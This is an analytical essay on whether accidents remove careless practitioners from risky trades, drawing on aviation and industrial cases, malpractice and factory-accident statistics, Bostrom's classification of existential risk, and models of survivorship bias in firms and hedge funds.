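# Can accidents correct risk-taking when a single failure would be catastrophic?

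## The claim that accidents weed out the careless

Selection by accidents is a change in who carries on a risky activity, caused by accidents killing, ruining or driving out careless practitioners more often than careful ones. A practitioner can be a person, firm, laboratory or state, and is careless if its yearly probability of causing an accident is high and careful if it is low. Writers on flying, building and finance have credited this process with limiting risk-taking, and where it works a trade needs less outside supervision. Its effectiveness is doubtful when failures are so rare that a careless practitioner can finish a career without one, or when a single failure could be large enough to harm everyone, including careful practitioners.

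Aviators express this idea in the saying that there are old pilots and bold pilots, but "no old, bold pilots". In *There are old pilots and bold pilots*, Popik traces the saying to Harry Copland, an American who first flew an aeroplane in 1911. The Boston Herald was already calling his remark famous in June 1934. People on Wall Street say the same about traders.

Lieutenant Colonel Arthur Holland of the US Air Force was nearly an exception to the proverb that there are no old, bold pilots. He had broken flight-safety rules at air shows since at least 1991, and in March 1994 he cleared a ridge in a B-52 bomber by an estimated three feet. On 24 June 1994, at Fairchild Air Force Base in Washington State, he flew another B-52 in a steep, slow turn around the control tower at about 250 feet. The aircraft stalled, hit the ground and exploded. The crash killed Holland, who had served for 24 years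 and was about to retire.

Three other officers died with Holland, and according to Time's *Way, Way Off in the Wild Blue Yonder*, two of them were aboard because their subordinates feared flying with him. One was Mark McGeehan, a squadron commander who had asked for Holland's removal from flying duty. When a superior refused, McGeehan decided to fly as Holland's co-pilot to protect his crews. The crash therefore removed the careless pilot late, and it also killed the officer who had tried to stop him. Kern (1995), in *Darker Shades of Blue*, blames failed leadership and a climate of apathy. Bringhurst and Palombi, in *Toxic Senior Military Leaders in the Cockpit*, argue that complacent commanders emboldened Holland by not punishing him.

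### Selection, learning and deterrence

People who say that accidents keep a trade careful may mean selection, learning or deterrence, and the Fairchild crash produced or could have produced all three. Selection removes careless practitioners, as the crash removed Holland. Learning changes how the remaining practitioners behave. Military and civilian instructors now teach the crash in courses on crew resource management, which trains crew members to share information and challenge one another. Deterrence is the care people take before any accident because they expect a loss or a penalty. The superior who had refused to ground Holland pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty at a court-martial and forfeited part of his salary for five months. A commander who knows this has some reason to ground the next such pilot.

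Selection works even if nobody learns from the accidents. A review of Nassim Taleb's book *Skin in the Game* on the website Fourmilab (2019) compares this process with evolution, in which a species adapts even though the organisms that die have learnt nothing. "Skin in the game" is Taleb's phrase for a decision-maker's own exposure to the harm he may cause. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013) criticises economists for studying penalties as deterrents while overlooking that they also remove incompetent risk-takers from the system. It argues that exposure quickly restrains people who knowingly hide risks, whereas people who misjudge risks in good faith do not respond to the incentive and are forced out only in the long run.

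The case of Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, shows that an accident can weed out a careless person whom the danger did not deter. Rush designed the Titan, a submersible that took passengers towards the wreck of the Titanic, and piloted it himself. US Coast Guard investigators found that he had ignored safety warnings and skirted regulations (Michigan Public, 2025). He risked his own life on every dive, which is about as strong an incentive as a person can have, but it did not make him careful enough. When the Titan imploded in 2023, selection worked only in the sense that the accident killed him, along with four others. *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* (The Republic) reports that investigators would have referred the case to the Department of Justice had he survived. Taleb and Sandis concede that exposure to the risk may not be sufficient, since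 overconfident chief executives invest heavily in their own companies and then take more risk.

The du Ponts, an American family of gunpowder makers, deliberately exposed themselves to the dangers of their own mills. Their house overlooked the powder yards, according to Hagley Museum and Library's *The du Ponts*, and a notice at the mills barred employees from any new or rebuilt mill until a member of top management had personally operated it. A rule like that gives managers a reason to be careful before anything explodes, but the work remained dangerous. In 1884 an explosion at the company's dynamite plant in Repauno, New Jersey, killed the founder's grandson Lammot du Pont and five others, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation. We can't tell from the explosion alone whether he was careless or unlucky.

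Selection, learning and deterrence depend on different conditions. Selection requires several practitioners who differ in how careful they are, some of whom remain after the accidents. Learning can happen with a single practitioner, provided he survives and finds out what went wrong. Deterrence requires only that people believe an accident would harm them, so it could in principle work against a catastrophe that has never occurred. Even then, its force is limited. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on cognitive biases, observes that even reckless scientists and faceless corporations need a world in which to pursue their goals, and concludes that if someone destroys the Earth, it will probably be by mistake. A further penalty does little to deter someone who already has every reason to avoid an outcome and causes it accidentally.

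### Five premises

Spelled out, the claim that accidents weed out the careless rests on five premises:

1. The careless have more accidents than the careful.
2. Accidents fall on those who caused them, or someone traces the accidents to them.
3. An accident removes the practitioner or shrinks his activity.
4. Removal outpaces whatever advantage carelessness brings.
5. Others survive to carry on.

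The premise that accidents weed out the careless can fail. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines the 1988 fuselage failure of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 and disputes the assumption that every technological failure goes back to an error somebody could have foreseen. If most accidents in a trade involved no such error, they would strike careful and careless practitioners nearly alike, and survival would depend on luck. But the claim can hold even if some accidents are nobody's fault, as long as careless practitioners have a clearly higher accident rate.

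The second premise holds fairly well on the road, because drivers are in the cars they crash. Taleb and Sandis illustrate the filter with bad drivers, who eventually leave the system and stop killing others. A builder, however, is elsewhere when the house falls down, and he can cut corners in the foundations, where an inspector is least likely to look. About 3,800 years ago, Hammurabi's code put builders at risk too, by ordering the death of a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. That remedy works only if someone can identify the culprit. Cook (1998) argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that catastrophe in a complex system requires several small failures to combine, each necessary and none sufficient. In such a case, there may be no good way to single out one responsible party.

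The third premise is that accidents remove the careless. This is certain for a pilot who dies, but much less certain for an organisation. A company can pay for an accident and go on as before. The people who took the risk may not lose any of their own money. Taleb and Sandis point out that a corporate manager who loses money for the shareholders does not return his earlier bonuses. An accident does not remove a practitioner who loses less from it than he gained from the carelessness that caused it.

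The fourth premise is that accidents remove careless practitioners faster than the benefits of carelessness add to their number. Carelessness usually brings some benefit before an accident happens, such as saved time, lower costs or admiration. Holland had a reputation as a "hot stick", and despite his record of violations he became chief of standardisation and evaluation, responsible for upholding his wing's flying standards. When a careless practitioner gains customers or rank, he expands, others copy him and newcomers join in. Two trades with equally deadly accidents can therefore end up with very different proportions of careless practitioners.

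The fifth premise is that others survive the accident. Hardly anyone states it, because it is always true in ordinary trades. The proverb about old pilots and bold pilots, for example, depends on old pilots still flying after a bold one crashes.

### Bostrom's grid

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a way of marking out the cases in which that last premise gives way. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people are at risk, and by intensity, meaning how badly each of them would fare. Scope is personal, local or global. An outcome is endurable if those affected can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly. The two scales give six cells, which Bostrom fills with these examples:

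| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |

He defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learnt to deal with other kinds of risk by trial and error, he argues, through many fires, epidemics, wars and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal, all of which humanity as a whole survived. He writes of existential risks: "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Waiting for an accident, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work if humanity cannot recover from the first error, so he calls for foresight and for preventive action whose costs people must bear in advance.

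The sentence is literally about learning, but it also applies to selection. Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, restates it as the absence of any opportunity for adaptive change, or "evolution". Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reach the same conclusion by considering ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and cannot keep playing. They note that people tend to prepare for a disaster after they have suffered one, a habit that "guarantees extinction" when the disaster is ruin. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes a similar point in computer science, where learning algorithms that proceed by trial and error work only on the assumption that catastrophe is impossible.

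Bostrom's statement rules out learning from an existential catastrophe, but leaves open what people can learn from lesser events of the same kind. He grants in a footnote that small meteor impacts help to quantify the probability of a large one, though he thinks most serious existential risks have no such precedent. In their dispute over trial and error, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with very few accidents, disagree about how much people can learn about large errors from small ones.

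The claim about accidents needs only a simpler division, between local and global failures. A local failure is an accident that leaves most other practitioners, and society, able to carry on. A global failure is an accident that destroys or permanently cripples everyone, including the careful. Only the existential cell of Bostrom's grid contains global failures. The thinning of the ozone layer is global in scope, but it counts as local here because practitioners and societies outlast it. Burton objects that Bostrom's scheme uses discrete levels where reality has gradations, and the same objection applies to this division. A war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave survivors who might learn from it, but it would not favour the careful, because it would kill careful and careless people alike.

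A failure usually becomes global because the harm spreads. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), contrasts a fallen bridge, a crashed plane or an exploded rocket, whose damage is contained, with an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and becomes harder to contain as it spreads. Taleb and colleagues add that analysts can establish whether a harm could spread by studying how the parts of a system connect, without having seen the failure or knowing its probability.

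### Rarity and reach

Rarity and global reach undermine different premises of the claim, though they are often grouped together as "low probability, high consequence". When failures are rare, a careless practitioner benefits from cutting corners every year and may retire before an accident removes him, so removal may no longer outpace the advantage of carelessness. There are still plenty of survivors who can study an accident when one does occur. When a failure is global, no survivors are in a position to carry on, however quickly accidents would otherwise have removed the careless.

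Low probability and global scope can occur separately. Bostrom treats probability as a separate dimension from scope and intensity. A severe accident at a nuclear power station is rare but local, and Taleb and colleagues, who want severe limits on genetically modified organisms, regard the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited and better understood. All-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union could have been global, and some people at the time did not think it improbable. Bostrom cites a report that President Kennedy once put its probability "somewhere between one out of three and even". Such a failure can be probable but never frequent, because it can happen only once. People who had escaped a likely catastrophe would therefore see the same clean record as people who had escaped an unlikely one.

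Where one of the claim's premises fails, an institution has to correct carelessness instead. If accidents strike regardless of care, it must judge conduct directly rather than count crashes. If the harm lands on other people, investigators and courts have to identify those responsible and hold them liable. If practitioners suffer the harm but carry on regardless, someone needs the power to close them down or withdraw their licences. If failures are rare, the institution must use inspections, permits or insurance premiums to remove the advantage of carelessness before an accident happens. If a failure would be global, any remedy that begins after the harm is too late, so the institution has to prevent the accident or change the activity so that a failure stays local. Where nobody can make people bear the risks they create, Taleb and Sandis similarly recommend changing the system so that errors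 have smaller consequences.

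## Where removal by accidents works

Accidents are most likely to remove careless practitioners in trades where failures are frequent, do only local damage and can be traced to whoever caused them. Factory work and medicine come fairly close to this. Records from both show whether some people really have more accidents than others, and the medical records also show whether those people then leave.

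An idealised example shows how fast removal could go. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real trade. Suppose that 50 careful practitioners each run a 1 per cent risk of an accident every year, that 50 careless ones each run a 10 per cent risk, and that any accident ends a practice. Nobody joins, nobody leaves for other reasons and nobody changes his habits. On average, the trade then develops like this:

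| Years | Careful left | Careless left | Careless share | Average yearly risk | Accidents so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 5.5% | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 17 | 28% | 3.5% | 37 |
| 20 | 41 | 6 | 13% | 2.2% | 53 |

A single formula gives the odds of careless to careful practitioners after t years:

odds after t years = starting odds × [(1 − careless rate) / (1 − careful rate)]^t

Each year 90 per cent of careless practitioners and 99 per cent of careful ones survive, so the odds that a survivor is careless are multiplied by 0.90/0.99, or ten-elevenths. The odds start at 1 and fall to 0.39 after ten years and 0.15 after twenty, when about 13 in every 100 survivors are careless.

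Even here, accidents reduce risk slowly. The odds take a little over seven years to halve, and the average risk takes 20 years to fall from 5.5 to 2.2 per cent. The trade has 53 accidents in that time, nine of which end the practices of careful people.

The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one accident in ten ended a practice, careless practitioners would still make up 45 per cent of the survivors after 20 years. The share would be the same if every accident ended a practice but the careless ran a risk of 2 per cent instead of 10. Careless newcomers, and any extra business that careless practitioners won before their accidents, would slow their removal further.

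### Carelessness or chance

A worker who has three accidents in a few weeks may be careless or merely unlucky. During the First World War, Major Greenwood (Major was his first name) and Hilda Woods collected figures on small accidents to women in munitions factories, which gave statisticians a way to tell the two apart. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, worked out how many women should have had no accident, one accident, two and so on if luck alone decided. When everyone runs the same constant risk, the proportion of people with k accidents is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, where λ is the average number of accidents per person. This is the Poisson distribution. For some 650 women who worked on six-inch high-explosive shells for five weeks, it fitted badly:

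| Accidents | Women observed | Expected if all ran the same risk | Expected if risks differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

By chance alone, about eight women would have had three or more accidents, but 26 did. More women than expected also had none. The last column comes from a model in which each woman has her own constant λ, and the λs follow a skewed curve, with many low values and a few high ones. Greenwood and Yule admitted they had picked this curve for convenience, but it fitted 14 sets of accident data reasonably well.

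The same counts give a rough measure of how much the women's risks differed. If the risks had been equal, the variance of the counts would equal their mean. The mean was 0.47 and the variance was 0.69. The difference of 0.22 estimates the variance of the women's underlying accident rates, implying that the rates had a standard deviation about as large as their mean. If the rates followed the curve that Greenwood and Yule used, the most accident-prone tenth of the women would have about a third of all the accidents.

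Five weeks of data cannot show that the same women would have kept having accidents. Greenwood and Woods therefore compared consecutive three-month periods and found correlations of about 0.4 to 0.7 between a woman's accidents in one period and in the next. The statistician Ethel Newbold reported that result and tested it on 8,962 men and women from a range of industries, who had 16,188 accidents in total. According to Newbold's *Practical Applications of the Statistics of Repeated Events, Particularly to Industrial Accidents* (1927), the correlations were about 0.2 to 0.6 in nine of the eleven groups she could check this way and negligible in the other two.

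Some of this stability may come from the job rather than the person, since a worker with a dangerous job will have more accidents year after year however careful he is. Newbold acknowledged that no statistical adjustment can separate a personal tendency from a constant difference in exposure. But she also had records of home accidents for four groups at one factory, where workers could have injuries from home treated in the ambulance room. Workers who had more accidents at home tended to have more at work too. Differences in how dangerous their jobs were cannot explain this correlation, though it was only 0.2 to 0.3.

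People can be prone to accidents for reasons other than carelessness. Newbold found that younger workers had more accidents even after she allowed for their inexperience, and that people who often visited the ambulance room with minor ailments also had more. If the factories had dismissed these people for their accidents, they would have lost some workers who would have become safer as they grew older.

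The accidents in these studies were mostly cuts, bruises and burns, and people who have many small accidents are not necessarily the ones who have serious accidents. Newbold cites a comparison of each man's minor accidents with those that kept him off work for at least a day, based on one year's records for 14,524 dockyard workers. In six of ten trades, men who had more minor accidents also tended to have more of the serious ones, with an average correlation of about 0.25. The other four trades showed no meaningful relationship, but serious accidents are so rare in a single year that the data could easily miss a real relationship.

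### Doctors with repeated malpractice claims

Records of malpractice payments in the United States cover much graver harm, including many deaths. In *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023) used a national database to compare claims paid on behalf of about 880,000 doctors in 2009–2013 with those paid in 2014–2018. Of the doctors with no paid claim in the first five years, 3.3 per cent had at least one in the next five. The figure was 12.4 per cent for doctors with one earlier claim, 22.4 per cent for those with two and 37 per cent for those with three or more. The researchers also simulated claims occurring at random among the doctors in each state. In the simulation, about 16 doctors nationwide had three or more claims in the second period, compared with 883 in the actual data.

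Past claims could predict future ones for reasons other than carelessness. Lawyers might be more willing to sue a doctor whose past claims are public, but the pattern was much the same in the 19 states that publish claims as in the states that do not. Specialty could also explain the pattern, because surgeons and obstetricians face more claims than other doctors, however careful they are. The national database does not record specialty, so Hyman and colleagues used data from Illinois, where past claims predicted future ones both within the high-risk specialties and within the others.

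Some doctors are therefore careless, or at least have a lasting tendency to incur claims, but removing everyone with a claim would be a crude way to find them. The study's counts imply that expelling every doctor with a paid claim in 2009–2013 would have removed about 40,000 people, 86 per cent of whom had no paid claim in the next five years. It would also have missed 83 per cent of the doctors who had a paid claim in 2014–2018, because they had none in the earlier period. Hyman and colleagues regard even one claim as an important signal. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that David Studdert, a health-law researcher at Stanford, called a single claim a weak signal and repeated claims within a short time an important one. These views are closer than they sound, because one claim raises a doctor's risk of another nearly fourfold, but only to about one in eight.

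Tracing harm to a particular doctor works only in part, because most errors never count against the person who made them. Hyman and colleagues cite earlier research which found that few medical errors lead to a claim, although most paid claims probably reflect negligence. A settlement can also name the hospital instead of the doctor, which keeps the doctor's name out of the national database.

In *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims*, Studdert and colleagues (2019) studied what happens to doctors whose claims do reach the record. They followed 480,894 doctors aged 35 to 65 from 2008 to 2015 and linked claims paid since 2003 to billing records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans. They counted doctors as having left practice if they billed Medicare one year but not the next. They expected claims to push doctors out through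 action against their licences, trouble with hospital credentials, more expensive or cancelled insurance, and lost referrals.

Claims did push doctors out, but weakly. About 3.4 per cent of all the doctors left each year. After adjustment for age, specialty and other differences, the odds of leaving were 9 per cent higher for doctors with one paid claim than for doctors with none, and 45 per cent higher for those with five or more (95 per cent confidence interval 20 to 74 per cent). Of the doctors with five or more claims, 92.8 per cent continued to practise. That is probably the share who continued from one year to the next, not to the end of the study, because the researchers coded departures year by year.

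The odds formula lets us compare these doctors with the imaginary trade. If 3.4 per cent of doctors without claims leave each year, 45 per cent higher odds of leaving mean that about 4.9 per cent of the doctors with the worst records leave. Over ten years, that difference would reduce the ratio of claim-prone to claim-free doctors by about 14 per cent, compared with a 61 per cent fall in the imaginary trade, where every accident ends a practice.

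An accident could also restrain a careless practitioner by shrinking his business, and there is some sign of this in medicine. Doctors with five or more claims treated 11 per cent fewer Medicare patients than doctors with none, though they did not clearly bill for fewer services. More worryingly, their odds of moving into solo practice were more than twice as high as those of doctors without claims, perhaps because hospitals and group practices had cut ties with them. Solo doctors have less access to advice from colleagues, and Studdert told Medical Xpress that solo practice was "the last place" for practitioners who endanger patients.

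### Lost customers and hidden causes

Customers can punish a firm even if no court or regulator closes it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces give firms a reason to take care, in addition to liability, when a product causes the accident, but discipline firms too little for other kinds of catastrophe. Market discipline should work well for airlines because a crash mostly kills the airline's own passengers, the public knows whose aircraft it was, and travellers on many routes can book with a competitor.

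However, a loss of customers can weed out careless airlines only if those airlines lose more customers than unlucky ones do. Passengers know much less than an airline does about its maintenance and training. They may avoid a careful airline that lost an aircraft to a manufacturer's mistake, or return to a careless one because its fares are low. If a crash frightens people away from flying, careful airlines lose business too. Similarly, a fall in the airline's share price would be evidence of selection only if investors marked down airlines at fault more than blameless ones, and if the loss were large enough to make the airline shrink.

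Customers, courts and regulators can act only if they find out who caused an accident. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military research facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. A failure of procedure and poor maintenance of the safety systems caused the release, and this is the kind of carelessness that accidents are supposed to correct. The harm was local, and many other laboratories survived. But Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the biological weapons programme continued. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

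The Soviet state ran the facility, controlled the investigation and decided what the newspapers could print, so a deadly accident removed nobody who mattered to the programme's survival. The false account also kept civilian laboratories from learning from the failure.

### How much of the improvement is learning

Learning has an advantage over selection, because an accident removes at most the practitioner who had it, while all the others can learn from it. Suppose that in the imaginary trade of 100 practitioners, accidents never end a practice, but each one leads every practitioner to cut his own risk by 2 per cent of its current level. The average yearly risk then falls from 5.5 to about 2.6 per cent in ten years, compared with 3.5 per cent under selection. The 2 per cent figure is arbitrary but modest. Practitioners can learn this way only if they hear about one another's accidents and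 find out what caused them.

People seem to learn less reliably from their own accidents, at least small ones. Newbold calculated how closely workers' accident counts in two periods should correlate if each worker's underlying rate never changed. The actual correlation was close to that prediction in nine of twelve comparisons, so there is little sign that workers became much more careful after an injury.

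The doctors' records are less static. If every doctor had a fixed rate of claims and none left, a claim from 2004–2008 should predict claims in 2014–2018 as well as one from 2009–2013. But Hyman and colleagues found that 8.4 per cent of the doctors with only an older claim had another in 2014–2018, compared with 12.2 per cent of those with only a more recent one. Some doctors may have become more careful. Others may have retired or left, and the study, which had no data on departures, would have counted them as practising without claims. The lower rate among doctors with an older claim could therefore reflect learning, removal or both.

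The fall in malpractice claims over time is a stronger test. Schaffer, Jena and colleagues found in *Rates and Characteristics of Paid Malpractice Claims Among US Physicians by Specialty* (2017) that the rate of paid claims fell substantially between 1992 and 2014. The number of paid claims fell by 75 per cent over 20 years, according to a review by Studdert and Mark Hall quoted in gutsandgrowth's blog post *Fewer Malpractice Cases Per National Practioner Data Bank* (2022).

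Removing doctors with repeated claims cannot explain a fall of that size. In the cohort that Studdert and colleagues followed, doctors with two or more claims made up 2.3 per cent of all doctors and accounted for 38.9 per cent of the claims. If all of them had left medicine before incurring any of those claims, 61 per cent of the claims would have remained. Most of them stayed, so selection must have reduced claims by far less than 38.9 per cent.

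The rest of the fall in claims cannot all be credited to learning. Studdert and Hall list tort reform, meaning laws that make suits harder or less rewarding, as one possible reason, and suggest that greater openness about errors may have made patients less inclined to sue. Either change could reduce claims even if doctors harmed as many patients as before. The claims data therefore put a fairly low upper limit on what removal achieved in medicine, but they do not show how much safer the remaining doctors became.

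## Rare failures: clean records mislead and the careless gain ground

Malpractice claims pushed few American doctors out of practice, and many hazardous trades have far fewer failures than medicine. Suppose that accidents become a hundred times rarer in the imaginary trade of 50 careful and 50 careless practitioners, and nothing else changes. Each careful practitioner now has a 0.01 per cent chance of an accident each year, and each careless one has a 0.1 per cent chance. Any accident still ends a practice, and the harm stays local.

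Each year now multiplies the odds that a survivor is careless by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991. After 20 years the careless still make up 49.5 per cent of survivors, compared with 13 per cent when accidents were frequent. Accidents would take about 2,100 years to reduce their share to 13 per cent. The trade can expect about one accident in its first 20 years and has a one-in-three chance of having none. A careless practitioner has a 96 per cent chance of finishing a 40-year career without an accident.

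Rarer accidents do not always mean less harm. If accidents were a hundred times rarer but each did a hundred times as much damage, the expected yearly harm would start out the same. Accidents would still remove careless practices about a hundred times more slowly, because each accident ends one practice however many people it kills.

### When carelessness pays

So far carelessness has brought no benefits in this example. Suppose instead that skipping precautions lets a careless practice grow 2 per cent a year faster than a careful one, perhaps because it charges less or finishes sooner. What matters then is the careless share of the trade's activity, not of its membership. The odds formula gains one factor, where g is the yearly growth advantage:

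odds after t years = starting odds × [(1 + g) × (1 − careless rate) / (1 − careful rate)]^t

Starting from an even split, the careless share of activity after 20 years is:

| Growth advantage of the careless | Frequent accidents (1% and 10% a year) | Rare accidents (0.01% and 0.1% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 49.5% |
| 2% a year | 18% | 59% |
| 5% a year | 28% | 72% |
| 10% a year | 50% | 87% |

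With rare accidents and a 2 per cent advantage, the trade's average yearly risk, weighted by activity, rises from 0.055 to 0.063 per cent over time.

The careless share falls only if the expression in square brackets is below 1, which means that:

g < (careless rate − careful rate) / (1 − careless rate)

When accident rates are low, the denominator is close to 1, so selection corrects a trade only if the gap between the careless and careful yearly accident rates exceeds the growth advantage of carelessness. Carelessness has to speed up growth by more than 10 per cent a year to gain ground when accidents are frequent, but 0.09 per cent is enough when they are rare. If only one accident in ten ended a practice, the threshold for rare accidents would fall to about 0.009 per cent.

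The 2 per cent figure is an assumption, and in some trades carelessness could be a disadvantage. Good maintenance prevents everyday breakdowns as well as disasters, and some customers pay more for care they can see. Carelessness is most likely to be profitable where a precaution guards only against the rare disaster, because the precaution then costs money every year and almost never has a visible benefit.

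### What ten clean years prove

Customers, employers and investors could in principle do the sorting that accidents fail to do, by choosing practitioners with good records. When failures are rare, however, almost everyone has a perfect record, and how much it proves depends on its length. If the yearly probability of an accident is p, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible after n clean years is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

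(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after n years without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the yearly rate is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure, and credited it to Hanley. They recommended it for more than 30 cases. With only ten years of records the rule is rough, giving a limit of 30 per cent when the exact limit is 26 per cent.

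Ten years without an accident therefore rule out only annual accident rates above about 25 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 accident-free years, and ruling out 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000.

In the rare-accident trade, a careful practitioner has a 99.9 per cent chance of going ten years without an accident, and a careless one has a 99.0 per cent chance. An outsider who initially puts the chance that a practitioner is careless at 50 per cent should lower it only to 49.8 per cent after seeing that record. In the trade with frequent accidents, the same record would justify lowering it to 28 per cent.

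An accident is much better evidence than a clean record. If there are equal numbers of careful and careless practitioners, the odds are ten to one that the first to have an accident is careless. But a single accident in 20 years exposes at most one of the 50 careless practitioners. Greenwood and Yule's method for studying munitions workers doesn't help either, because it depends on some people having several accidents. Even if practitioners always kept working after an accident, only about one rare-accident trade in a hundred would include anyone who had two within 20 years.

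Pooled records can limit estimates of a group's average failure rate, but they don't show which members are careless. If 300 practitioners have ten clean years each, their 3,000 years put the average rate at no more than about 0.1 per cent a year.

The rule of three can also mislead when used to compare practitioners. For a newcomer with ten clean years, it gives an accident rate of up to 30 per cent a year, while a veteran firm with one accident in a century has an observed rate of 1 per cent. The newcomer looks far worse, mainly because its figure is a worst case and the veteran's is an average. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods like this can make assessments incoherent.

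Judging a practitioner with no failures requires information from outside the record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the information available, partly because different starting assumptions meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting advice when no failures have occurred yet. For a hazardous trade, that information would include how practitioners design, maintain and test their equipment. Outsiders seldom see it, and practitioners may have reasons not to collect it. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, expects fear of lawsuits to discourage leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing the new risks their work may pose.

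### Learning from the survivors

Newcomers often learn a trade by copying people who have succeeded in it. The management scholar Jerker Denrell argued that, because observers see fewer failures than successes, this spreads risky and unreliable management practices (his conclusion is summarised in Hirshleifer and Plotkin, 2021, *Moonshots, investment booms, and selection bias in the transmission of cultural traits*). Suppose that a safe method always earns 10, while a risky one earns 20 half the time and otherwise ruins the firm. If ruin counts as zero, both average 10, but anyone who looks only at surviving firms will find that the risky method earns twice as much.

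Hirshleifer and Plotkin built a model of how such errors pass from firm to firm. Firms decide one after another whether to adopt a project that is either good, and usually succeeds, or bad, and usually fails. If firms could see all earlier results, they would eventually abandon a bad project. In the model, however, successes are more visible than failures, and firms do not allow for this. Suppose a bad project fails 60 per cent of the time, and firms hear of every success but only half the failures. They then hear of 30 failures for every 40 successes, so the project seems to succeed 57 per cent of the time. The resulting boom may collapse after a run of visible failures or last for ever.

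When disasters are rare, observers can draw the wrong conclusion even from an honest and complete record. Ten years of a trade's results may include no disasters, and the extra profits of the careless will then look like the reward of a better method.

Survival can also become a worse sign of quality the longer it lasts. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) demonstrates this with a simulated industry of 50 firms. Half the firms are skilled, and skill adds one point to performance. The rest of a firm's performance is luck, which it draws once on entry and keeps. Every period, the worst-performing tenth of firms leave and new ones replace them, half of them skilled.

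If luck follows a normal bell curve, the proportion of skilled firms among the survivors rises steadily. If luck has a long tail, so that extreme values are much more common, the proportion first rises and then falls back towards one half. In that case, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

The fall happens because each round of removals raises the performance a firm needs in order to survive. The model's formulas give the following proportions of skilled firms among those that clear a given bar:

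| Performance needed to survive | Skilled, if luck follows a bell curve | Skilled, if luck has a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

One point of skill substantially improves a firm's chance of reaching a score of 1. But when luck is long-tailed, a firm that scores 10 almost certainly had an extremely lucky draw, and an unskilled firm is nearly as likely to get one.

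Denrell and colleagues set out four conditions for the proportion of skilled firms to decline. Luck must have a long tail, skill must have a limited effect, a firm's luck must persist from one period to the next, and competition must keep raising the bar for survival. If firms draw new luck every period, each period is a fresh test of skill and the proportion of skilled firms keeps growing.

The last condition limits what the model can show about accidents. A pilot only has to avoid crashing to survive, regardless of how often other pilots crash. Denrell and colleagues found that when survival depends on a fixed standard like this, the proportion of skilled firms never falls. Accidents alone therefore do not increase the share of careless people among survivors, but when accidents are rare, they reduce it extremely slowly.

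The model fits better where practitioners compete for profits, customers or promotion, and where carelessness improves their results until an accident happens. In another simulation, no firm left the market, but firms that did better than the market average grew by 10 per cent each period and the others shrank by 10 per cent. Average skill, weighted by market share, again rose and then fell when luck had a long tail. A firm's leading position in such an industry is poor evidence of its competence, and would be even weaker evidence if carelessness also raised performance.

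### How a fund manager can imitate skill

Hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds that often keep their strategies secret, are an unusually clear case of hidden risk. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) prove that a manager with no skill can copy a skilled manager's results for years without knowing how they were achieved. The unskilled manager does this by selling options, which work here like insurance policies. The seller collects a premium now and pays out only if, for example, share prices fall below a set level.

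A fund manager can try to beat government bonds by 10 per cent every year by selling enough options to enlarge the fund by a tenth. If the event the options insure against does not happen before they expire, he keeps the premiums and reports an excellent year, but if it does happen, the fund loses everything. A manager who wants to multiply a year's return by x can do this with a chance of ruin of at most 1 − 1/x. For a 10 per cent gain, that is about 9 per cent a year, which leaves him a 38.6 per cent chance of ten excellent years in a row. A manager who adds only 1 per cent a year has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years without ruin.

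The imitator's growth advantage offsets his risk of ruin. He grows by a factor of 1.1 with a probability of 1/1.1, and the product is 1, so on average he does as well as an honest manager who has no skill and holds bonds. New money can then put him ahead of that manager, because investors who see him earn the same returns as a skilled manager have no reason to give him less.

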